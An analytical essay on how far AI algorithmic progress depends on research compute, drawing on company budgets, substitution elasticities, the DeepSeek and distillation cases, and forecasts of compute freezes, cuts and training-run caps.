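Most of the compute that AI companies buy for research doesn't go into training the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. The final training runs of its released models accounted for 9.6% of that. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that had to publish their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

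For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took total research compute from the accounts and estimated the cost of the final runs themselves. They divided each model's training FLOP by the useful calculations a chip does in an hour, then multiplied by an hourly rental price of $1.50 to $3. The results are rough. For example, MiniMax's share falls from 22.6% to 12.2% without its video models, whose training compute is especially uncertain.

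The other 77–90% of spending pays for experiments, but also for generating training data and for models that the companies never release. Experiments probably make up a smaller share of FLOP than of spending, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Even so, a company that thought it could find good methods without running experiments would have little reason to spend its money this way.

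### Chips and salaries

The same companies spend more on research compute than on all their employees, including those who do no research.

| Company and period | Research compute | All staff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 3.0 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 2.5 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | About $3.1 billion | At least 1.9 |

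Epoch AI collected the Chinese figures. Anthropic's figures come from the prospectus it filed in October 2026 for its initial public offering. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates the compute for training, research and the company's own use of its Claude models. The staff costs are calculated from figures in TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, which gives $4.8 billion for the first three quarters and $1.7 billion for the third quarter alone.

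Anthropic's total compute bill has since grown to nearly $10 billion a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is almost six times its staff costs, but the bill includes the chips that serve customers.

In research and development generally, people cost more than equipment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites US National Science Foundation data in which labour makes up about 70% of spending.

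A company's budget can indicate how much it believes research depends on compute, if we assume that research effort is proportional to compute^a × labour^b. A company gets the most research effort for its money when the last dollar it spends on chips adds as much effort as the last dollar it spends on people. This happens when spending on compute divided by spending on labour equals a/b. A company that spends twice as much on compute as on labour is therefore acting as if a were twice b. If a and b add up to 1, a is 0.67, and a tenfold cut in compute with labour unchanged would divide research effort by 4.6.

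An elasticity of 0.67 is close to the 0.65 that Forethought's interviews imply, and about three times the 0.22 from the Slack poll of safety researchers. But we can infer only the ratio of a to b from a budget. Doubling both chips and staff may not double research effort, because some of the work would be duplicated. The exponents would then add up to less than 1, and values of 0.4 and 0.2 would lead to the same budget as 0.67 and 0.33. The AI 2027 team's elasticity of 0.4 is therefore compatible with what companies spend.

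### Why budgets are imperfect evidence

A company can often rent another thousand chips at about the going price, but excellent researchers are scarce, and to attract a few more it may have to raise everybody's pay. It may then stop hiring while another researcher would still be worth more than her salary, which makes labour look less valuable than the company believes it is. Pay is also hard to measure. Nearly two thirds of Anthropic's staff costs in the third quarter of 2026 were stock, so the ratio depends on how one values shares whose price has risen very fast.

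**Chips are scarce too.** According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's prospectus describes "a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". In the first half of 2026 the company earned nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute to serve customers, yet it used about two thirds of its compute for training, research and internal work. The customers it turned away might have paid less than the average, but keeping chips for research probably cost it more in lost sales than the chips' rental price. If so, the ratio understates how much Anthropic values research compute.

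**Contracts last for years.** Anthropic bought much of its 2026 capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, and it must pay Google and Amazon minimum amounts whether or not it uses the chips. So its 2026 spending partly reflects what its managers expected in 2024 and 2025. They may also let researchers use chips the company has already paid for on experiments that would not have justified buying them.

**Investors influence the budget.** OpenAI has promoted its lead in compute to investors, as taekim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, so buying chips can help a company raise money as well as do research. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic and also rent computing power to it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*. If an investment comes with an understanding about where the money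 will be spent, that spending is weak evidence of what the company would have bought otherwise.

**Some compute now does the work of staff.** Anthropic's figure includes the cost of running Claude for its own employees. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Accountants record as compute the cost of an AI system that writes code, but in the formula it belongs under labour. As companies automate more of their research, budgets will become a poorer guide to the value of experiments.

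Although these problems distort the ratio in both directions, they probably don't explain all of the contrast with ordinary research. AI executives seem to value compute highly, which counts against the suspicion that the whole industry underrates it. But researchers mostly don't set these budgets. A researcher who tells a pollster that she could manage with a tenth of her chips may work for an executive who would never risk it. If so, she might be underestimating her dependence on compute, or the executive might be overspending.

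### Whether labour can replace compute

The formula with fixed exponents also rests on an assumption about how easily researchers can make up for missing chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by about σ%. If σ is 0, extra labour is useless without extra compute, just as an extra driver is useless without an extra bus. A large σ means that either can largely replace the other.

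This is a different quantity from the compute elasticity, which is constant only if σ is 1. For other values, one can write

research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ,

where K and L are compute and labour relative to their present amounts. The halves mean that a small change in either currently matters equally.

| σ | Effort with a tenth of the compute | Effort with 30 times the labour |
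|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | No gain |
| 0.5 | 18% | 1.9 times |
| 1 | 32% | 5.5 times |
| 2 | 43% | 10.5 times |

At σ = 0.5, even unlimited labour would only double research effort. At σ = 2, research would continue fairly well through a severe chip shortage, and millions of AI researchers could speed it up enormously.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on a few leading laboratories by comparing changes in the ratio of compute to labour with changes in their relative price. In their baseline version, compute and labour are strong substitutes. In their alternative version, which allows for the growing size of near-frontier experiments, σ is about 0.

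The answers differ because the two versions count compute differently. In the baseline, a FLOP today is the same input as a FLOP ten years ago. The alternative version is based on the assumption that researchers need experiments of a reasonable size relative to the largest models, say 1% of the compute of a frontier training run, so each useful experiment takes more compute as training runs grow.

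To see how much this matters, suppose that over several years the price of a FLOP falls by 90%, wages double, and both compute per researcher and the size of frontier training runs grow 100-fold.

| | Counting FLOP | Counting frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per researcher | 100 times as much | Unchanged |
| Price relative to wages | A twentieth | Five times as high |
| Implied σ | 1.5 | 0 |

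The same data on chips, staff and spending point to opposite conclusions depending on how compute is measured. Compute became much cheaper per FLOP, and companies bought much more of it for each researcher, as we would expect if it could replace labour. But when compute is measured by the number of experiments it can run, it became five times as expensive and companies did not cut back at all, as we would expect if nothing could replace it.

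The choice between the versions depends on whether small experiments predict what happens in large models, the same question as in the dispute about scale-dependent improvements. Whitfill and Wu also lacked good data on research compute and wages, but better data on these would not settle that question. They planned randomised trials to measure σ directly.

One forum critic argued that a low σ doesn't fit the history of the field. He estimated that compute for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while labour had grown 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If neither could replace the other, the shortage of researchers should by now have made extra chips nearly worthless, yet companies keep buying them. A defender of the low estimate accepted this as an objection to measuring compute in FLOP. But he thought the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run had hardly grown,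 and might have shrunk, so compute could still be scarce.

The critic then imagined a company with OpenAI's chips but a staff who thought ten times more slowly. If σ were near 0, this company would have no use for more compute, because its staff couldn't keep up with the experiments its existing chips could run. That seems wrong, since the staff could have a program try thousands of designs. The defender said this was probably the strongest argument against his version, but not a devastating one.

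The question was still open in October 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a theoretical model of AI systems improving AI, cites Whitfill and Wu's result and leaves bottlenecks in experiment compute to future research.

### An eleventh of the chip time

Companies that can't get enough chips might show how far ideas can replace chips. The best-known case is DeepSeek, a Chinese company subject to US export controls. Epoch AI notes that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million on H100s, about 11 times as many. The H800 matches the H100's peak speed on the relevant arithmetic but has worse memory and slower connections to other chips. At the prices Denain and Wu assume, DeepSeek's final run would have cost between $4 million and $8 million.

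Better ideas partly explain how DeepSeek trained a strong model with an eleventh of the chip time. Epoch AI credits a mixture-of-experts design, a form of attention that needs less memory, and lower-precision arithmetic where possible. But we can't tell from a single training run how much compute it took to find those ideas, or whether DeepSeek used its own compute to find them.

The comparison also depends on Meta's choice of design. Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, while DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion, also about an eleventh of Llama's number. This mixture-of-experts design could therefore account for nearly all of the difference in chip time. Researchers had published the idea years earlier, so comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Llama is a poor way to judge what DeepSeek invented because it was short of chips. The design is also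 one of the improvements that seem to become more valuable with scale, so it is an odd example of ideas replacing compute.

The 2.788 million hours exclude experiments. If the final run's share of DeepSeek's research compute was between the 9.6% at OpenAI and the 22.6% at MiniMax, the total would be 12 to 29 million hours. The higher figure is nearly as much as Meta used for its final run. Meta ran experiments too, so the ratio between the companies might still be large, but developing DeepSeek-V3 from scratch would cost more than its final run alone.

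### Borrowed discoveries

DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals also learned from companies with more chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how developers with a tenth of the compute might keep up by inventing better methods, copying other people's, or training on the outputs of stronger models.

Epoch AI doubts that developers with few chips can invent faster than those with many. A shortage of chips pushes people to find ways to save compute, and DeepSeek has published several. A company with smaller training runs also loses less if a risky idea fails. But the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. This suggests that compute helps people make discoveries, though the evidence is confounded because rich companies also attract talent. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000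 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Developers can copy an advance quickly. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came fairly close to matching it, though they knew only the outline of its design. On one measure of accuracy, the team's system scored 80.3% to AlphaFold's 90.2%, with about half the training compute. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Knowing that an approach works saves a developer many failed experiments.

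Developers with few chips probably gain most from distilling stronger models. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model, R1, into smaller ones. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 62.1% on a set of hard science questions, where R1 scored 71.5%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8% on the science questions. Distillation can therefore transfer a narrow skill with little compute, but very small models lose much of the larger model's other ability.

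Chinese companies appear to do this with American models too. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and says MiniMax alone extracted more than 13 million exchanges. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained about 100 billion tokens this way, while DeepSeek's distillation of R1 used about 4 billion. In its prospectus, Anthropic attributes 5–7% of its 2026 revenue to customers who broke its terms of service. According to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, these customers probably include other AI laboratories.

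Epoch AI guesses that learning from stronger models shrinks a tenfold gap in compute several-fold but doesn't close it. Companies behind the frontier still seem to need many experiments. Denain and Wu expected these companies to spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs, since they can skip ideas that others have already ruled out. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share is about the same as OpenAI's. The evidence isn't strong, because it covers only three companies and the estimates are very uncertain, but neither MiniMax nor Z.ai has avoided most of its research costs by copying others.

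### Half a year behind

By October 2026, the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The gap in everyday use could be wider, because hacking is only one skill and developers may tune their models to the tests.

The growth rates in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* imply that effective compute at the frontier grows 10- to 30-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with equally good algorithms but a tenth of the training compute would be 8 to 12 months behind. A lag of six and a half months corresponds to 3.5 to 6.3 times less effective compute, so the chip-limited developers would have made up a factor of roughly 1.6 to 2.9 in some other way. This factor is fairly close to Epoch AI's guess about the benefit of learning from stronger models, so there is little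 need to assume that these developers are unusually good at using compute efficiently.

The calculation depends on its assumption of a tenfold gap, which may be too large or too small. Epoch AI found that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so the gap between Anthropic and Z.ai was larger still. But Chinese companies may have more chips than official sales suggest. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a difference that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad.

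Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening". Epoch AI thinks this could happen because export controls limit Chinese companies while American ones build enormous data centres. Tang's remark is more believable because it doesn't flatter his company, but an executive who wants more chips also has a reason to call the gap serious.

Chip-limited companies have so far stayed surprisingly close to the leading developers, with a lag of half a year. But they did so while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept spending more, publishing some results and selling access to their models. The lag therefore reflects catch-up progress, and the whole field would probably do worse than these companies have if it had only a tenth of its compute. If chip-limited companies fall further behind, that will be evidence that ideas can't fully replace compute.

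## How a biased judgement would change forecasts when compute is limited

Forecasters have to choose numbers for their models before better evidence is available. If researchers misjudge how much algorithmic progress depends on compute, the error can enter a forecast in two places: the compute elasticity, which forecasters base partly on polls of researchers, and the past rate of algorithmic progress, which they often extend into a future with less compute.

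Neither error affects forecasts much while compute keeps growing at its usual pace. A forecaster who credits ideas with progress that came from compute can still predict next year's progress correctly, provided that ideas and compute both keep growing as before. The errors matter more when compute growth slows. Epoch AI expects this to happen even without new laws, because larger projects take longer to build and investors prefer to see returns from one expansion before paying for the next. Local politics can also slow growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that local opposition stopped in the first three months of 2026.

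A forecaster who sets the elasticity too low will expect researchers to keep finding new methods with few chips. One who sets the past rate too high will expect too much from algorithms when compute stops helping. Both errors make a shortage of compute look less serious than it is, so correcting them moves the forecast date for advanced AI later. If the forecaster relied on safety researchers who overrate compute, correcting for that moves the date earlier.

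Forecasters may also have already corrected for this bias. Kokotajlo and Lifland took an elasticity of about 0.22 from their poll of safety researchers and raised it to 0.40. To argue for a later forecast, a critic has to argue that the true value is above 0.40, not just above 0.22. If the respondents overrated compute, the adjustment moved the estimate further from the truth.

### When compute stops growing

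In the forum argument about a moratorium on data centres, one person guessed that AI progress would slow to a quarter of its speed if compute stopped growing. A member of the AI Futures team checked this guess against the team's model, which forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* defines this as an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. The model also forecasts takeoff, the period between the automated coder's arrival and superintelligence.

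With one colleague's preferred settings, the automated coder arrived in 2030 and takeoff lasted 1.33 years. When the team member stopped the growth of both training and experiment compute at the start of 2027, the automated coder arrived in 2039 and takeoff lasted well over five years. The wait for the automated coder grew from about three years to about twelve, which matched the guess.

He then worked out by hand why the model gave this answer. Experiment compute was roughly tripling each year, and the team expected this to slow to a doubling by 2030. The human workforce was doubling each year, and the team expected that to slow to 1.5-fold. He used the model's compute elasticity of 0.4 and assumed that 100 times as many people would give three times as much research effort. In a typical year, then, growth in compute multiplies research effort by about 1.4 and growth in labour multiplies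 it by about 1.15. Compute's share of the growth in effort is

log 1.4 / (log 1.4 + log 1.15) ≈ 70%.

If compute stops growing, research effort grows at only 30% of its former rate. Algorithmic progress slows over several years rather than falling to 30% immediately, because researchers keep the chips they already have. It slows because new ideas get harder to find and effort no longer grows fast enough to compensate. The team member judged from a rough curve, which he marked as possibly wrong, that algorithmic progress would average about half its old pace over the first 12 years. The curve seems to be fine, since solving the usual growth equation gives 49%. Growth in training compute, which had supplied about half of all progress, also stops, so overall progress would average about a quarter of its old pace over the same period.

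The 70% depends on the elasticity, so a biased poll would change it. The table below assumes that compute grows 2.45-fold a year before the freeze, that labour multiplies research effort by 1.15 a year, and that training compute supplies half of all progress. The last column shows how long the field would take after the freeze to make as much progress as it used to make in three years.

| Compute elasticity | Compute's share of growth in research effort | Time to make three years' progress |
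|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 62% | 10 years |
| 0.4 | 72% | 13 years |
| 0.6 | 79% | 18 years |

A forecaster who used 0.4 would underestimate the wait by five years if the truth was 0.6, and overestimate it by three years if the truth was 0.25. Although the share in the middle column rises by only 17 percentage points, the growth that remains after the freeze falls by nearly half, from 38% to 21%.

These calculations leave out automation. AI workers would make up for some of the missing chips, but they would also compete for a fixed number of experiments. The team member thought these effects roughly cancelled out in this case, and the full model's 12 years is close to the 13 in the table.

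The date of the freeze matters at least as much as the elasticity. When he moved it from the start of 2027 to the start of 2029, the automated coder arrived in March 2031, only about a year late. A freeze stops compute from growing but leaves developers what they already own, so it has little effect on a milestone they have nearly reached. Takeoff still stretched from 1.33 years to about four. Freezing in 2027 instead of 2029 therefore delayed the automated coder by another eight years, as much as the whole difference between the top and bottom rows of the table.

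### When developers lose nine tenths of their compute

A cut is harsher than a freeze because it takes away chips that developers already use. The 2026 LessWrong post on takeoff with ten times less compute estimated that a tenfold cut would make progress about six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. The baseline is a company whose compute stays frozen at the full amount, so this slowdown is in addition to any caused by the freeze itself. In the post's scenario, the company cuts everything in proportion, including experiments, training runs and the chips that run AI researchers.

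Models that multiply total training compute by current algorithmic efficiency handle such a cut badly. If the modeller cuts the total by ten, the company's best AI model becomes much worse, even though the company still has it. If the modeller leaves the total alone, each new algorithm improves every FLOP the company has ever used, and the cut hardly matters. The post avoids both errors by treating training as one continuous run, in which a new algorithm improves only later FLOP.

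Let T be the training FLOP that the company uses in a year and S its algorithmic efficiency. Each year the company adds T × S to its stock of effective compute, E, so the stock grows at the rate T × S/E. Efficiency improves at a rate proportional to research effort divided by S^b, where b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, a company whose algorithms are twice as efficient needs twice as much effort to keep improving them at the same rate.

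When the two companies have the same effective compute, the one with fewer chips moves N times more slowly, and its algorithms are s times as efficient as the other's because it took longer to get there.

1. It spends a tenth as much on training, with algorithms s times as good, so its stock grows s/10 times as fast. This must equal 1/N, so s = 10/N.
2. Its algorithms improve more slowly for two reasons. It has 10^a times less research effort, and its next idea is s^b times harder to find. In the long run the stock grows as fast as efficiency does, so N = 10^a × s^b.
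3. Substituting 10/N for s gives N = 10^((a+b)/(1+b)).

If b is close to zero, the company can find plenty of new ideas to replace its missing chips, and it slows only by the factor lost in research effort, 10^a. If b is very large, there are hardly any ideas left to find, and the slowdown approaches a factor of ten. With a at 0.4 and b at 0.3, the company progresses 3.5 times more slowly and reaches each level of capability with algorithms 2.9 times as efficient as those its rival used to reach that level. With b at 2, it progresses 6.3 times more slowly, and its algorithms are only 1.6 times as efficient.

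Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that each doubling of research input has brought between 0.4 and 3.6 doublings of software efficiency, with a median of 1.2. The exponent b is approximately the inverse of that number, which puts it roughly between 0.3 and 2.5, with a middle value of about 0.8. Nobody has measured either exponent well, so the slowdown factors below only illustrate how the formula behaves.

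| Compute elasticity a | b = 0.3 | b = 0.8 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| 0.4 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| 0.6 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 7.4 |

Bias in the elasticity a matters less when b is large. Raising a from 0.25 to 0.6 increases the slowdown by 86% if b is 0.3, but by only 31% if b is 2. When ideas are hard to find, a company can't do much to replace lost training compute, even if its researchers manage well with few experiments.

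But forecasters usually infer b from history, by dividing the growth rate of research effort by the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, so they can't choose it independently of the elasticity. Anyone who raises the elasticity must also conclude that research effort grew faster in the past, because compute was growing fast. If it took more effort to produce the same progress, ideas must be harder to find. A mistake about the elasticity therefore enters the calculation twice, once directly and once through b.

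With the growth rates from the freeze example and algorithms that improve threefold a year, elasticities of 0.25, 0.4 and 0.6 give b values of 0.33, 0.45 and 0.62, and slowdown factors of 2.7, 3.9 and 5.7. The highest slowdown factor is more than double the lowest.

A mistake about the past rate also changes b. If the elasticity is 0.4 but algorithms improved only 1.3-fold a year, b is 1.9 and the slowdown rises from 3.9 to 6.2. That changes the slowdown more than raising the elasticity from 0.4 to 0.6 does. It fits the post's finding that most of the uncertainty in its slowdown factor came from uncertainty about the current rate of software progress. The other main source was the elasticity, which the team got by polling researchers.

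The post's median of six is at the higher end of the table partly because it describes takeoff, when AI systems do most of the research and experiments limit progress more than they do today. For a cut two years before the automated coder, the median was about five. A real cut might hurt more than the post suggests, because some new methods require a company to retrain a model from scratch, which the idea of one continuous run leaves out.

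### Extending the past rate

Some forecasts don't model the search for algorithms. They assume that algorithms keep improving at a past rate while training compute stays fixed. Ho and colleagues' rate is usually rounded to threefold a year, which compounds to a 243-fold gain over five years. At the 1.3-fold a year that Byrnes estimated for the core learning algorithm, the gain would be only 3.7-fold. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so a 243-fold gain equals 3.4 years of that growth, while a 3.7-fold gain equals about ten months.

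This difference could decide whether a cap on training runs works. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. According to the proposal, the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so governments would also have to prohibit research on better algorithms, even though such a ban would normally be a bad idea.

| Annual improvement in algorithms | Gain after five years | Time until a run of 10²⁴ FLOP matches one of 10²⁶ FLOP today |
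|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 243 | 4 years |
| 1.9-fold, the 13-month doubling estimated at fixed compute | 25 | 7 years |
| 1.3-fold | 3.7 | 18 years |

If algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year, the compute cap would stop preventing developers from matching today's largest models before most governments had finished a second term. If it grew only 1.3-fold a year, the cap would work for a generation, and a ban on algorithmic research would be much harder to justify.

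The lower rate would understate progress under a compute cap because it omits better data and most of post-training, which would continue to improve models. The threefold rate would probably overstate progress by including scale-dependent gains that a cap would prevent.

The simple extrapolation also assumes that researchers keep all the experiment compute they would otherwise have had. This is reasonable under a cap on individual training runs, because companies could still buy more chips for small experiments, but it is wrong under a freeze on chips. If experiment compute stops growing too, the 243-fold gain over five years shrinks to about 29-fold, assuming an elasticity of 0.4 and the same growth rates as before.

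A regulator should worry about both kinds of bias, which lead to different mistakes. If capabilities researchers persuade the regulator that algorithms improve 3-fold a year when the true rate is 1.3-fold, the regulator might restrict research unnecessarily. If safety researchers persuade the regulator that the rate is 1.3-fold when it is 3-fold, the regulator might expect 18 years of protection and get four. The second mistake seems worse for anyone who fears what the models could do.

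### When compute keeps growing, but more slowly

Investors and builders might by themselves slow the growth of compute without freezing it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* forecasts how such a slowdown would affect the time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. From 2019 to 2025 this horizon doubled every seven months while compute also grew exponentially. The paper's model treats experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, so these steady rates imply that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of the horizon.

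As a check, Parker Whitfill and his co-authors compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. This holds the algorithms constant, so the horizon should rise in a straight line with compute when both are on logarithmic scales. A single slope for both families accounted for about 91% of the variation, and 95% after they adjusted for how well each model balanced its size against its training data. This is weak evidence, because it covers only two families and other models of progress would also predict a straight line.

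They then used OpenAI's own projections of its spending on compute, in which growth slows after about 2028. AI systems would then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, four years later than the 2029 date given by extending the trend. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens during the years of slow growth. There were also signs that the returns to compute diminish in the largest models, and allowing for this extended the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

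The main model assumes that labour contributes nothing to research, so a critic could object that the forecast assumes what the bias argument tries to prove. An alternative version gives labour two thirds of the weight and experiment compute one third. In that version, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of the horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main model. Labour makes so little difference because OpenAI's staff grew only about 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its compute, and because training compute improves models directly, whatever happens to the search for algorithms. Researchers could therefore be quite wrong about the elasticity without changing this forecast much.

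The forecast depends more on the authors' stated assumption that AI systems will not start to accelerate research by themselves. If AI labour can replace experiment compute, progress could speed up even while compute growth slows.

### When AI systems do the research

An error in the elasticity also distorts forecasts of how much AI workers could speed up research on a fixed number of chips. In the example from *Takeoff Forecast*, the whole staff works 30 times faster. Algorithmic progress then becomes 13 times faster with an elasticity of 0.25, about 8 times faster with 0.4, and about 4 times faster with 0.6. Someone who underrates compute will therefore overestimate the effect of automation and underestimate the effect of limits on compute.

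A stronger version of the objection holds that AI labour will soon run into a hard limit. Tom Davidson examined it in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a rough research note that Forethought published in April 2025. Critics point out that labour and capital in American manufacturing have an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7. In the formula for research effort that allows the two inputs to be imperfect substitutes, this means that ρ is −0.4. If labour and compute start out equally important, the most that unlimited labour can do is to multiply research effort by

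0.5^(1/ρ) = 0.5^(−2.5) ≈ 6.

Davidson thinks the limit is further away. He later accepted that the field's history is evidence against such a low ρ when compute is measured in FLOP, and put ρ above −0.2, which raises the maximum speed-up from 6 to at least 32. Measuring compute by the number of near-frontier experiments instead made the limit harder to dismiss, but he doubted that it would matter much before research had become ten times faster. He argued that plentiful AI labour could design better experiments and find ways to run them faster, and that no other science has reached a point where more research effort is worth nothing.

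He conceded that waiting for experiments could become a problem. If researchers need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, and they can't find a way to make experiments finish sooner, then even a company with plenty of chips can't speed up indefinitely.

Davidson may be right about takeoff, but his argument does little to weaken the case for limiting compute. Changing ρ from −0.4 to −0.2 raises the maximum benefit of AI labour from 6-fold to 32-fold, but it hardly changes the effect of a tenfold compute cut, which leaves 24% of research effort at −0.4 and 28% at −0.2. People who disagree strongly about whether AI will soon accelerate its own development can therefore still agree on roughly how much a cut would reduce research effort.

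Newer work examines the whole loop in which better AI leads to better algorithms and then to better AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and his co-authors derive a condition for progress to keep accelerating when human labour and compute stay fixed. It requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

- the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort,
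- the proportional increase in research effort from one more unit of AI capability,
- the increase in capability from a given proportional improvement in algorithms.

They assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so the first quantity is 1. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index and estimate the third quantity at 6.5 points. The second quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each additional point.

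The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold speed-up. Cunningham and his co-authors think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold speed-up over 16 points would be only 9% per point. They expect the figure to rise as AI systems improve.

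A mistaken past rate would enter through the first quantity. The estimates collected in the paper range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to 10-fold. If research effort still tripled each year, the threshold would be 42% at the lowest rate and 7% at the highest. At 10-fold, the present 9% would already be enough for acceleration to sustain itself. A forecaster who gives algorithms too much credit for past progress could therefore announce that the loop had closed years too early.

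The role of experiments affects the second quantity. One of the paper's methods for estimating it multiplies the share of research spending used to run AI researchers by a number between 0.15 and 0.3. Even with the higher number, a company would need to spend half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold, which is impossible if experiments need most of the budget. Companies don't publish this share, though OpenAI said in July 2026 that the part of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

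Early gains from AI agents that do research may also lead forecasters to overestimate later gains. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot clears the low branches quickly but may not be able to reach the top of the tree. If agents mostly find easy improvements, a company might see impressive progress for a year and then depend on people and large experiments again.

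In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists called their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They listed possible bottlenecks in data, training compute, experiments and the compute that runs AI systems, but did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What the range means for limits on compute

Every combination in the tenfold-cut table gives a substantial slowdown. If takeoff would last two years with compute frozen, a tenfold cut would stretch it to about 5 years at the table's lowest slowdown factor, 2.6, and to about 15 at its highest, 7.4. Supporters of such a cut can therefore argue that it would lengthen takeoff without showing that researchers are biased. But they need to know the elasticity and the past rate to say whether it would add enough time for a particular purpose, such as solving a technical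 safety problem.

The effects of different compute limits depend on different judgements. A cap on the size of training runs still allows small experiments, so its effect depends mainly on how fast algorithms improve at a fixed scale. A freeze on chips also slows the search for algorithms, so the elasticity matters too. A freeze is much less effective if it comes late. In the example, starting it in 2029 instead of 2027 shortened the delay by eight years. A cut would still be effective then, because it removes chips that developers already rely on.

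The same numbers weaken the case for a policy that lets compute grow while holding back algorithms. Forethought describes one such proposal, *AI 2040*, in which the largest training runs would grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035. If experiment compute also grew a millionfold, research effort would rise about 32-fold with an elasticity of 0.25, 250-fold with 0.4 and 4,000-fold with 0.6. Regulators would have to keep nearly all of the new compute from being used to look for better methods. Here, someone who underestimates how much algorithmic progress depends on compute would be too optimistic about the policy, because the added compute would produce more progress than they expected.

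Developers would also adapt to a compute limit. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that companies with vast amounts of AI labour could move to kinds of research that need fewer experiments, a shift the model doesn't include. A polled researcher who imagines losing most of her chips may not think of such research either, since she has little reason to pursue it today. If there is a lot of it to do, the slowdown would be smaller than the formulas suggest, even if estimates of the present elasticity are right.

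A government could reduce its dependence on these forecasts by measuring progress after a limit takes effect. Each year it could test the best available methods at the maximum permitted size and compare the results with the previous year's. To hold capability steady, it would have to lower the cap to a third of its level if efficiency at the cap had improved threefold, but by less than a quarter if it had improved 1.3-fold.
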